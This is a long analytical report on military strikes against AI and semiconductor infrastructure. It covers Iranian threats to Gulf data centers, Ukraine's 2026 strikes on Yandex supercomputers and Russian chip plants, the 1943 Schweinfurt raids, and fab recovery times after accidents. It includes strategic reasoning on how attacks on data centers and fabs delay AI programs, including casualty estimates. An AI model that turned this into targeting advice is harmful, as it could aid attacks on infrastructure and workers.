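The most valuable AI target in the Gulf was still under construction. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in 2025, was to hold five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles. At roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the density of today's largest American sites, the campus would hold about six million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world's present total. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming the first phase, Stargate UAE, as a possible target.

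Emirati officials started reviewing the plan soon after the March attacks. Reuters' sources said the project will now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are also considering air defenses, jamming equipment and underground halls, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

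G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, replied that work was progressing as planned. That is compatible with the sources' account, because they expect the $30 billion, one-gigawatt first phase to go ahead at its original site with extra protection. The first 200 megawatts, due by the end of 2026, would hold around 240,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.6% of the world's total. Losing them would be expensive but would barely slow American AI.

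The extra protection may be affordable. Walls and protection for servers add about 5% to 7% to the price of a data center, according to Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof panels and so has an interest in a low figure. That would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for the whole first phase. Interceptors and tunnels would cost extra. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* mentions that insurance has also become more expensive but gives no amount.

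In March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that investors and analysts expected businesses to spread their data more widely, which would benefit Europe, while the Emirates stayed active in AI. An adviser told Fattah and colleagues that by September local investors were still undeterred, while foreign investors were split between carrying on and waiting. Amazon agreed to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

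Iran renewed its threats in October. Fortune reported that Rezaei said cables, data centers and AI facilities in the region could become targets if heavy fighting resumed. Later that month, a senior Guards official spoke of seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz, and an unnamed security official told Reuters that Iran would also try to prevent their repair.

Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through the strait, so cutting the cables there would again mainly harm the Gulf. It could also disconnect a Gulf data center from its foreign customers. A training run could continue if its data were already on site and it did not depend on chips in another country.

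## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers, 2026

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs its leading search engine. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers within four days. Iran's strikes in the Gulf had damaged ordinary cloud sites, but two of the Yandex sites also housed supercomputers that train language models. Sanctions prevent Yandex from simply ordering new chips for them. The Yandex strikes are the closest real case to an attack on a stock of AI chips whose replacement is already blocked.

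### Strikes and counterstrikes

Russia attacked data centers first. From September 23, its forces damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies in Ukraine, hitting some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). The Russian Defense Ministry claimed that the sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian military. Iran had made a similar claim about Amazon's data centers. The attacks disrupted internet access and television in Ukraine. But Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

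Ukraine's first strike, on the night of October 7, started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow. Nobody was hurt, but the whole site stopped working. It occupies former premises of a machine-tool plant with links to the defense industry, and at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the plant or the data center. The next strikes left little doubt that Yandex was a target. On the night of October 8, drones hit its largest data center, in Kaluga, and disabled part of it. On the night of October 10, they hit a third, in Vladimir, and the whole site went offline.

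Ukraine then turned to other companies. On October 14 it struck an AI data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building in Balakovo. Four days later it hit one in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's counterpart to Facebook.

Benson (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets. They also fit a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's biggest businesses, in which Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses. President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, though others soon disputed this. None of these reasons concerns AI development, so any delay to Russian models may have been only a side effect.

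### Yandex's three supercomputers

The speeds in the table come from CNews's *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026), and the starting years and ranks from ServerNews's *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026). A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

| Machine | Site before the strikes | Running since | Tested speed (petaflops) | World rank, June 2026 |
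|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Sasovo | 2021 | 21.53 | 101 |
| Galushkin | Vladimir | 2021 | 16.02 | 134 |
| Lyapunov | Sasovo | 2020 | 12.81 | 161 |

They were the three fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers in Russia. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell in the ranking, partly because sanctions made it hard to upgrade. By November 2026 a machine needed 22.74 petaflops to enter the top hundred, slightly more than Chervonenkis has, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026).

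All three machines use Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that is two generations older than Blackwell. The ranking measures arithmetic at a higher precision than AI needs, and an A100 is rated at 19.5 trillion operations per second at that precision. If the machines reach about two thirds of their rated speed in the test, which is common, they contain nearly 4,000 A100s in total. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100 for AI work, so the three machines together equal roughly 1,200 H100s, about as much computing power as one megawatt of Colossus 2 provides.

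Yandex may well own other AI chips, since companies enter machines in the ranking voluntarily. Its largest site, in Kaluga, held none of the three ranked machines.

### Two accounts of the damage

A week after the first strike, the independent science outlet T-invariant published an assessment, which appeared in English as Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). T-invariant described all three supercomputers as out of service indefinitely. Four specialists were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They explained that smoke can ruin electronics the flames never reach, because soot conducts electricity and combustion products corrode metal. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

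In its first comment on the machines, on October 26, Yandex said that all three were unharmed and that it had removed them from their old locations and was installing them at new ones. They would go back to running Yandex's services and training language models "once brought back online", according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reports that a source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the machines do not depend on one another. Yandex also told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it would spread them over different sites (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026).

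The specialists were reasoning from how fires generally affect electronics and do not appear to have inspected the machines. Yandex could inspect them, but it had customers and shareholders to reassure and no wish to tell Ukraine that the strikes had succeeded. If it wanted only to avoid further attacks, though, it might have preferred Ukraine to think the machines were wrecked.

The two accounts are also closer than they look. "Unharmed" could describe a machine whose chips survived but whose boards needed cleaning, or whose power supplies and cables were left behind in a burned building. Yandex's account does conflict with the prediction of years of delay, which assumed that many of the chips were beyond saving. It is more likely than not that most of the chips survived, because Yandex would have had little reason to move and reinstall three wrecked machines, but only running the machines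 would confirm this.

Even by Yandex's account, the strikes caused some delay. When the company announced the move, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov had been out of service for 18 days, and the company gave no date for restarting them.

### Later evidence and open questions

In its third-quarter results on October 29, 2026, Yandex confirmed that the attacks had damaged part of its infrastructure and said it was still assessing the consequences. By then, 18 days after the last strike on one of its sites, it had restored the main functions of all its services, and engineers were working on the rest. By comparison, Amazon's two Gulf regions were still impaired after six months, though Iran kept attacking there.

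The quick recovery is weak evidence about the supercomputers, because email, maps and taxi orders run mostly on ordinary servers, and Yandex still had three undamaged data centers. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, said the company had moved its key systems to reserve sites prepared in advance, and that his ministry had helped it find additional ones.

Yandex also said it would keep developing its own foundation models and did not plan to raise capital spending in 2026, because it had already invested in reserve capacity and bought the equipment it needed. Flat spending is consistent with the claim that the supercomputers survived but does not prove it, because a company that cannot buy replacement chips will not spend money on them either.

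Yandex withdrew its forecasts for the year, saying that results were hard to predict after the attacks. It had expected revenue to grow by about 20% and adjusted earnings to reach 350 billion rubles (about $4.3 billion), according to BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» отозвал опубликованные прогнозы по выручке* (2026). But revenue had grown by only 16% in the first nine months and by 12% in the third quarter, so Yandex was already likely to miss its revenue target before the attacks. This makes the withdrawal weaker evidence of damage.

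The present condition of Yandex's supercomputers, the number of chips lost and the length of the interruption are all uncertain. *Суперкомпьютеры России* (2026), a SecurityLab blog, notes that the world supercomputer ranking records a past test result, not whether a machine works today. A new Yandex language model would not prove that the machines are working, since the company might have trained it before October or on other chips. Better evidence would be a dated restart, a new test result from one of the machines, or an independent eyewitness account.

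### Taxis, courts and railways

Millions of Russians use Yandex every day. The outages extended beyond its search engine to taxis, shared cars, food delivery, maps, email, banking and streaming, and to government agencies and private firms that rely on its infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026). The websites of Russian Railways and several regional governments had trouble on the first day. Some commercial courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Yandex made its cloud services free until the end of October.

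The disruption was worse because Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which prevented them from keeping the kind of foreign copies that had helped Ukraine. Similar rules had left some banks in the Gulf without a lawful backup. Fortune reports that Yandex had practiced for an accident that disabled one data center, but not for losing three in four days. The reserve sites that Shadaev mentioned may have been large enough for only the most important services.

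The harm fell almost entirely on Russia, so Ukraine avoided the problem of striking a third country. But at least two of the three sites both trained models and ran services that ordinary people use, so Ukraine could not hit the training machines without also disrupting those services.

Russia also failed to defend the sites, and it was not immediately clear why. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Russia does not have enough air defense to cover its large territory. After the strikes, the digital and defense ministries discussed how to protect data centers, and Yandex said it would move to a more distributed infrastructure.

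### Putting a site out of action and destroying its chips

The servers in a data center can be moved by truck, even though the building can't. If Yandex's account is right, it evacuated nearly 4,000 A100s within 15 days of the last strike. At the usual eight to a server, they fill fewer than 500 servers. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that data centers are vulnerable because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and take a lot of labor to build, which is true of the buildings.

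The length of the delay depends heavily on whether the chips survive. Suppose a strike hits data centers holding half of a program's compute. If the chips survive and are running elsewhere two months later, the program has lost one month's work at full capacity. If the chips are destroyed and can never be replaced, the program keeps losing a month's work every two months.

An attacker may not know which of these has happened. Satellite images can show a burned roof, but not the condition of the processors underneath. After a strike, the attacker may have to choose between hitting the same building again, which may already be empty, and searching for wherever the owner has moved the chips. Yandex had publicly named the sites of its supercomputers, and employees in Sasovo had shown off their equipment only weeks before the attack. The company's announcement did not name the new locations.

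A frontier developer would find an evacuation much harder. Yandex's three machines need perhaps two or three megawatts, which many data centers could spare. Colossus 2 contains hundreds of thousands of chips and can draw more than a gigawatt. An empty building with enough power and cooling for them is unlikely to be available. The owner could divide the chips among dozens of smaller sites, but spare power was already scarce. Many of the surviving chips might sit in storage until their original site was repaired. Destroying buildings and power equipment could delay a large program for months even if most of its processors survived.

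Moving chips also does not protect them during the first attack. If the fires had destroyed the racks, Yandex would have had no chips to move. Its experience suggests that an attacker should not assume that every chip in a damaged data center is lost, but it does not establish a general survival rate.

### When replacements are blocked

American export controls bar the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to Russia, so Yandex can't count on new chips to help it rebuild, as an American developer might. Martin expects the A100s to be hard to replace, so their loss could be lasting.

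This also makes old chips more valuable. Yandex moved machines that were five or six years old and still plans to train foundation models on them, though frontier developers have usually switched to newer chips by that age. That supports the idea that a program cut off from new chips would keep using its old ones for much longer.

But the block on Russian purchases probably has gaps, as the smuggling of AI chips into China suggests. About 1,200 H100s would match the AI performance of all three Yandex machines. They would cost around $41 million at their original price of $34,000 each, excluding servers and networking. Yandex invested 115 billion rubles, about $1.4 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, so it could afford the chips at several times that price.

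It may not find a smuggler able to deliver the chips, or may not be willing to take the legal risk. Still, a wait of several years is plausible only if the controls work well against fairly small purchases, and sanctions are less effective at keeping out 1,200 processors than at preventing a country from building a data center like Colossus 2.

Combining a strike with a trade ban could help some attackers but not others. The United States already restricts the chips that China can buy, so an American strike on Chinese data centers would destroy chips that China would have trouble replacing from abroad, although Huawei could make more at home. China could not stop American companies from buying replacement chips made in Taiwan unless it used force or a blockade against the suppliers.

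The Sberbank strike was different because the building was unfinished. If no AI chips had arrived, the attack delayed only the site's opening. For a Russian company, that would be less serious than losing chips, since it can hire builders more easily than it can buy advanced processors. Such a delay might hurt an American developer more, because it has chips on order and needs powered buildings to put them in.

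### Russia's distance from the frontier

Assessments of the damage to Russian AI varied widely in the weeks after the strikes. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cited experts who thought that restoring the infrastructure could take months or years. Martin expected a further setback for Russia but minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was nowhere near the leading edge. A Kremlin-aligned university estimated that Russia was as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

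All of these assessments came before Yandex announced that its supercomputers had survived. Klimarev's assessment now looks too strong, unless the announcement was badly misleading. Martin's conclusion about the global race holds whatever condition the machines are in.

Meduza warned in its introduction to the T-invariant article that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November. A few thousand old processors were enough to prompt that warning, which suggests how little compute Russia was known to have. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A run of 10^26 operations would take all three of Yandex's machines at least four years, running continuously.

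A frontier developer would have more sites and newer chips than Yandex, and it could move compute away from customers to continue its research. It would also have far more to repair or relocate after a successful attack. These differences have opposite effects on the delay, so scaling up the length of Yandex's interruption would not reliably estimate the delay to an American or Chinese program.

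## Ukraine's strikes on Russian chip plants, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine attacked Russian chip plants long before it attacked Yandex's data centers. Between October 2024 and July 2026 it targeted a factory in Bryansk at least five times, and in June 2026 it hit another in Voronezh. Neither plant is known to make AI chips. They supply simple parts for weapons, and Ukraine attacked them so that Russia would have fewer missiles. But the Bryansk plant has been attacked and repaired several times, which makes it the best modern evidence of how repeated attacks affect a chip maker.

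### Five attacks on the Bryansk plant

The Bryansk plant, Kremniy El, opened in 1958 and is Russia's second-largest maker of microelectronics, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Strikes the “Brain” of Russian Missiles, Destroying Key Microchip Plant* (2026). It stands about 110 km from the Ukrainian border. The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) reports that 94% of its output goes to the Defense Ministry, though that share seems to date from 2017. The plant's annual output was worth 3.9 billion rubles, or about $40 million, which is what TSMC takes in in roughly two hours.

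Drones had already attacked the plant in 2023. The table covers the attacks since then.

| Attack | Reported damage | Halt in production | Evidence of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2024 | Production and office buildings, power supply | Confirmed by the company, length unknown | The next attack halted production again |
| January 24, 2025 | Part of the production facilities, a store of finished goods, power supply | Confirmed by the company, length unknown | More staff in 2025, and many workers on site in March 2026 |
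| April 28, 2025 | Accounts conflict | None reported | |
| March 10, 2026 | Main production building, a parts warehouse | About six months, according to Ukraine's military | Only reports of repairs |
| July 7, 2026 | Not yet known on the day | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two halts are fairly certain because the company itself reported them, and a military supplier has little reason to invent a stoppage. After the October attack, the company announced that it had lost power and its production chains were interrupted (Euromaidan Press, *Key Russian military factory of microelectronics halts work after Ukrainian drone attack*). The plant's director, Oleg Dantsev, said the main task was to restart as soon as possible and meet the plant's targets "unconditionally" (*One of largest microelectronics manufacturers in Russia announces suspension of operations* (2024)).

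In January 2025 the company told the state news agency TASS that six drones had damaged the plant and that it had suspended work, according to The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack*. To suspend work again, the plant must have restarted, perhaps only partially, less than fourteen weeks after the first halt began.

The April attack adds little evidence. The Russian Telegram channel Astra reported direct hits, according to hromadske's *Drones target Bryansk’s Kremniy EL factory, key Russian arms supplier* (2025), but OSW, a Polish research institute that follows the war, found no information about any. Kyiv Independent's *Drones reportedly strike Russian plant producing parts for missiles, radars* (2025) also relied on Telegram channels, along with a Ukrainian official.

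The next major strike came more than ten months later, and by then the plant was evidently working again. Its workforce had grown from 1,700 in 2024 to 1,800 in 2025, according to Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation based on public sources. Frontliner also reports that the strike came during a shift change, when many workers were on site.

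### The six-month estimate of March 2026

Ukraine used drones in the earlier attacks, but its missile strike in March 2026 did much more damage. Ukraine's General Staff said the strike had stopped production for about six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months* (2026). RBC-Ukraine gives no basis for the attacker's estimate.

Other Ukrainian assessments were more severe. The analyst group Cyberboroshno studied satellite images and concluded that the main workshop was almost completely destroyed and that the plant would be out of operation indefinitely (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* (2026)). The military news site Defense Express predicted the day after the strike, before anyone could have inspected the machines, that even a partial recovery would take years (Charter97's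 *Defense Express* (2026)).

The satellite images are the closest thing to independent evidence, though a Ukrainian group interpreted them. The regional governor confirmed the attack and that people had died, but that doesn't establish how badly the plant was damaged. The Ukrainian figures leave some doubt that the destruction was total. The General Staff put the fire in the main building at about 1,000 square meters, while the dimensions given by Defense Express imply an area of nearly 20,000 square meters for the whole hall. Blast, dust and water can ruin machines well beyond the flames, so the burned area is a minimum estimate of the damaged area.

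Later evidence is even more limited. ATESH, a pro-Ukrainian partisan movement, said its agents had found production still halted and the Russians rushing to restore it, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* (2026).

Ukraine attacked the plant again on July 7, seventeen weeks after the March strike. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Defense Plants, Crimea Rail Bridges, Belgorod Fuel Depot* (Zavadska, 2026) lists it among that night's targets, and 24 Kanal's *Горит ВПК России* (2026) reports that the General Staff was still assessing the damage. The plant may have resumed some production, or Ukraine may have wanted to undo the repairs.

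The six months would have ended in September, and no independent source has confirmed whether the plant has reopened. The damage visible from above makes a long halt likely, but every published estimate of its length comes from the Ukrainian side.

### Voronezh, sanctions and old machines

On June 22, 2026, Ukrainian missiles hit a plant in Voronezh. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Strikes Electronics Plant in Voronezh, Killing At Least 5* (2026) identified it from images as the Voronezh Semiconductor Device Plant, which calls itself one of Russia's largest silicon foundries. The regional governor, Alexander Gusev, confirmed significant damage.

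It is not entirely clear which company was hit. The Moscow Times links to the website of VZPP-Mikron, while the Ukrainian news agency UNN names VZPP-Sborka ("sborka" is Russian for "assembly"). The company's identity affects any guess about repair time, because an assembly line is usually easier to replace than a line that processes wafers.

The plant is on Taiwan's sanctions list, and TechNews expects it to struggle to restart (*烏克蘭精確攻擊俄羅斯半導體工廠*, 2026). Western and Asian suppliers cut Russia off after the full-scale invasion of 2022. Smugglers can still bring in machines, but the foreign engineers who install and maintain them are harder to bring in. UNITED24 Media makes the same point about the Bryansk plant, which had used American and Japanese technology.

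Russian chip makers also rely on old equipment, which would remain a problem even if the sanctions ended tomorrow. *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (CNews, October 2026) gives figures from Element, the country's main microelectronics group. About 43% of Element's chipmaking equipment dates from before 1990 and another 15% from the 1990s, while 27% has no recorded year. Only 4% dates from 2020 or later.

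Element replied that a machine's age reflects the technology it was built for, not its condition, and that nobody mass-produces new equivalents for its oldest processes. That means a plant that loses one of these machines can't simply order another. Defense Express thought the Soviet equipment at Bryansk would also be hard to replace, because its manufacturers have closed. Russia could move old machines from one plant to another, but that would reduce output at the plant that gave them up.

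Building new capacity is slow even without an attack. Element has postponed a production line for power components by three years, to 2029, after Sberbank demanded a complete rethink of the project, according to CNews' *Запуск производства силовой электроники отложили до 2029 года* (2026). Rebuilding a bombed military supplier would probably get higher priority, but it would require many of the same scarce machines and engineers.

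### Deaths and injuries in both cities

Bryansk governor Alexander Bogomaz at first said that the March 2026 strike had killed six people and injured 42, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. The official toll later rose to 47 wounded and seven dead, only one of whom was a plant employee.

Frontliner also reports claims by local residents that between 17 and 200 workers died and that the authorities removed bodies at night. These claims rest on rumor and social media comments, and the range is too wide to be of much use. The official count of seven is best treated as a minimum, because it implies that a strike on the main building during a shift change killed only one employee. Debris that fell elsewhere in the city may explain some of the other deaths.

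The Voronezh strike killed six plant employees, five women and a man, according to Vesti's *Появился список сотрудников завода в Воронеже, погибших при ракетном ударе ВСУ* (2026), a report by Russian state media. It also injured more than 60 people and damaged several apartment buildings. Gusev said most of the staff had reached a shelter in time, although the building was severely damaged, so the toll could have been far higher if they had not.

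The earlier drone attacks killed and injured fewer people. The Bryansk plant reported no injuries in January 2025, and in April the wider attack on the region killed one person and injured another.

Attacking a chip plant puts more people at risk than attacking a data center. A data center needs few staff once it is running, and nobody was hurt when Ukrainian drones shut down Yandex's data center in Sasovo. Kremniy El employs 1,800 people and produces $40 million worth of parts a year. TSMC employs more than 80,000, most of them in Taiwan, and its fabs run day and night. An attack on several of those fabs could kill hundreds or thousands of workers unless they had warning and somewhere to shelter.

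### Did Russia make fewer missiles?

After the March strike, UNITED24 Media predicted that the loss of Kremniy El would halt production of the Iskander and the new Izdeliye-30 missiles. No public production figures show that this happened.

Russia kept attacking. OSW describes further strikes on Kyiv in July 2026, including one that killed three people on July 8. But an army can fire stored missiles or send drones instead, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to how many missiles its factories are making.

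Even a measured fall would be hard to trace to one chip plant. Ukraine had also struck the Votkinsk plant, which makes Iskander missiles, and in October hit an electronics plant in Oryol, according to Safronov's *Missiles Strike Russian Oryol Proton Plant, Which Manufactures Electronics for Missiles* (2026).

Missile factories can use stored chips while a supplier is closed. A factory with a six-month supply of a certain chip could maintain production through a six-month closure. If the closure lasted nine months, the factory would lose three months of production, or less if it found some of the chips elsewhere. Nobody outside Russia knows how large these reserves are. The strikes may have reduced them, since the January 2025 attack damaged a store of finished chips at Kremniy El and the March 2026 attack damaged a warehouse of materials.

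Russia also imports parts for its missiles. Ukrainian military intelligence found parts from the United States, Switzerland, the Netherlands, China, Taiwan, Germany and Belarus in the Izdeliye-30 missile. Missiles require far fewer chips than a frontier AI program does, so even a modest smuggling operation can help sustain missile production.

Other Russian plants could take over some of the work. The country's largest chip maker is in Zelenograd, near Moscow, and Ukrainian intelligence lists 20 companies involved in making the Izdeliye-30. But Dantsev has said that Kremniy El is the only supplier of components for many military products. Replacing those parts could mean redesigning and retesting the equipment around them. Some interruption in missile production is therefore plausible, but the predicted halt remains unconfirmed.

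### Ball bearings at Schweinfurt, 1943

The best-documented campaign of this kind took place in the Second World War. American planners looked for a small industry essential to the German war economy and chose ball bearings, which nearly every vehicle, aircraft and machine needs. Plants in and around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings.

American bombers attacked the Schweinfurt plants on August 17 and October 14, 1943. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined the industry's records and questioned the people who had run it. Its *Summary Report* on the European war (1945) found that Schweinfurt's output in September 1943 was 35% of the level before the first raid. The second raid also did severe damage. But the attackers lost 36 of about 200 bombers in August and 62 of 228 in October, and they did not return for four months.

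During the pause, Germany put one official in charge of the industry, with first claim on workers and materials, and moved production elsewhere. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearings, and factories drew on large stocks. Sweden also kept selling Germany bearings until Allied pressure reduced the trade in 1944. The machine tools had survived much better than the buildings around them, which the Survey found was common in attacks on factories. Despite further raids, production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found "no evidence" that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

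Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, thought the Allies had come close to stopping German arms production. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*, he argued that repeated attacks on all the bearing plants at once would have crippled it within two months and stopped it within four. Speer knew the industry firsthand, but he was writing long after the war about something that never happened, and he had a reputation to protect. The official history of the American air forces, edited by Wesley Craven and James Cate, also describes the raids as more effective than the Survey's verdict suggests. It calls the October attack the most damaging of the Schweinfurt raids and the one that forced Germany to reorganize the industry.

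The economist Mancur Olson took the opposite view in *The Economics of Target Selection for the Combined Bomber Offensive* (1962). He argued that a small, specialized industry is a poor target even if its product seems indispensable. Because the industry is small, a large economy can afford to rebuild it or pay for substitutes.

These views differ mainly on what would have happened if the bombers had returned sooner. The raids sharply reduced bearing output, but Germany's reserves and improvisations lasted through the pause in bombing. Speer thought faster and wider attacks would have exhausted them, while Olson's argument implies Germany would have found more.

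The Survey's findings on synthetic fuel show that repeated attacks could work. Beginning in May 1944, the Allies attacked the large Leuna plant 22 times, returning as German crews repaired it, and its output averaged 9% of capacity over that period. The fuel industry was also much larger than the bearing industry and harder to replace, which supports Olson's argument as well as Speer's.

The campaign against Kremniy El looks more like the bombing of Schweinfurt than that of Leuna, because the plant had time to recover between attacks. The first three attacks came about three months apart, and the next major one came more than ten months later. Until March 2026, Ukraine had interrupted production there but had not ended it.

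### How these plants differ from a leading-edge fab

Russia's own chip makers reach about 90 nm at best, according to UNITED24 Media, while Nvidia's current chips are made at 3 or 4 nm. Many of the parts made in Bryansk are of a 1980s type. The older plants use simpler, cheaper machines. Defense Express mentions a German lithography tool at Bryansk worth more than $300,000, while an ASML EUV machine costs around $200 million or more.

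Old machines also tolerate rougher conditions. The Soviet equipment at Bryansk was less sensitive to dust than modern tools, and many of the machine tools at Schweinfurt could run again after the roof fell in. The machines in a leading-edge fab are much less likely to survive a roof collapse.

Unlike Kremniy El, TSMC could legally buy replacement machines and have its suppliers' engineers come to install them, though it would have to wait its turn for the most advanced ones. A Russian plant may need only a cheap machine but be unable to find a seller.

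A leading-edge fab depends too heavily on its clean rooms and supplies to spread its machines among ordinary factory buildings after an attack, the way German bearing makers could.

AI developers would also find it harder to get by on smuggled or stored parts, because they install chips by the hundred thousand and have few to spare.

Every new German tank needed new bearings, so production would have had to stop once the stocks ran out. But an AI program cut off from new chips could keep working with the chips it has, although it would stop growing.

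## How long chip plants take to recover from accidents and to build anew

The plants that Ukraine hit in Bryansk and Voronezh make simple parts on old machines. As of early December 2026, there are no reports of anyone bombing a leading-edge fab, so the closest evidence of how fast one would recover comes from earthquakes and fires. For a plant beyond repair, the time it takes to build a new one is a better guide.

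### Five accidents

In the table, full output means the plant can process as many wafers as before. The output lost at Wuxi and Naka is a rough estimate from published capacity figures, some of which were production targets.

| Accident | Damage | Time to full output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, Taiwan, September 1999 | Long power cut, broken furnace tubes and masks | About 11 days at UMC | A quarter of UMC's September revenue, an eighth of October's |
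| Fire, SK Hynix, Wuxi (China), September 2013 | Burned machines, contaminated clean room | 4 to 5 months | About 2.3 months of output |
| Fire, Renesas, Naka (Japan), March 2021 | 5% of one clean-room floor, 23 machines | 14 weeks | About 7 weeks of output |
| Earthquake, TSMC, April 2024 | Ruined wafers | 3 days | NT$3 billion ($92 million) |
| Earthquake, TSMC, January 2025 | Ruined wafers | At most 20 days | NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million) |

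Taiwan's 1999 earthquake, of about magnitude 7.6, did little damage to TSMC's fabs. Their air, water and power systems withstood it, according to Semiconductor Digest, but full electricity returned only on the fifth day. TSMC's production was at 20% of normal that day and 90% three days later. TSMC (1999) had predicted a slightly slower recovery, to 80% by September 30. Taipei Times (1999) reported that UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, needed 11 days to recover and would have needed fewer without the power cut. UMC (1999) expected to scrap less than 10% of the wafers it had in production.

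The power stayed on during the April 2024 earthquake. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). None of its EUV lithography machines were damaged. The January 2025 earthquake was weaker but cost more, partly because aftershocks continued for days. TSMC (2025) reported normal operations on February 10 and left its outlook for the year unchanged. A minute of shaking can ruin wafers that took months to make, but the machines can start on new ones almost immediately.

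Recovery from the two fires took much longer. The Wuxi fire started while workers were installing equipment and stopped production of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory, for a month. Kuo (2013), in *SK Hynix's Wuxi Fab to Recover Fully from Fire Damage*, gives the plant's capacity as 30,000 wafers in October and 70,000 in November, compared with a normal 130,000. World DRAM supply fell by 10% in one month, and prices rose by nearly 20%.

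SK Hynix recovered as fast as it did because it had other plants. It moved machines from a Korean factory to Wuxi and switched some Korean production from another type of memory to DRAM. It also got suppliers to install new machines in three weeks instead of the usual four to six. Kuo expected full capacity by mid-January 2014, and *SK Hynix Q4 net profit hit by plant fire* (2014) reported that production would be normal by the end of that month. Since wafers take weeks to process, Kuo did not expect normal output of finished chips until early March, six months after the fire.

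At Naka, an electrical fault set fire to a machine that plates wafers with copper. Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021) put the burned area at 600 square meters and found no damage to the building. Production in the building still stopped for four weeks. The company had to clean the clean room's floors, walls and ceiling and replace its air filters. Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) reports that this work took three weeks and up to 1,600 outside workers a day.

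The plant restarted at just under 10% of its pre-fire capacity, and Renesas aimed to reach 100% by the end of May (*UPDATE 6*, 2021). It had reached only 88% by then because the last replacement machine didn't arrive until May 27. Production returned to normal on June 24, and Renesas expected shipments to follow in the third week of July, four months after the fire (*UPDATE 10*, 2021).

### Why these plants restarted and others did not

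All five accidents left the building standing and most of the machines usable. The owners also kept their trained operators and the machine settings that engineers had refined over years. Recovery mostly meant checking and recalibrating machines, replacing broken parts and cleaning. Outside help arrived quickly. For example, teams from the toolmakers were repairing equipment at TSMC within a week of the 1999 earthquake.

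Two other fires came closer to destroying a plant. One burned for almost 36 hours in October 1997 in a new fab in Hsinchu that belonged to UICC, a joint venture between UMC and several North American companies. Smoke and water ruined every chipmaking machine, and one partner expected the fab to stay closed for up to a year, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Fire destroys equipment at UICC fab in Hsinchu, Taiwan* (1998). The partner made that forecast soon after the fire, and the plant's machines were far simpler and easier to buy than today's.

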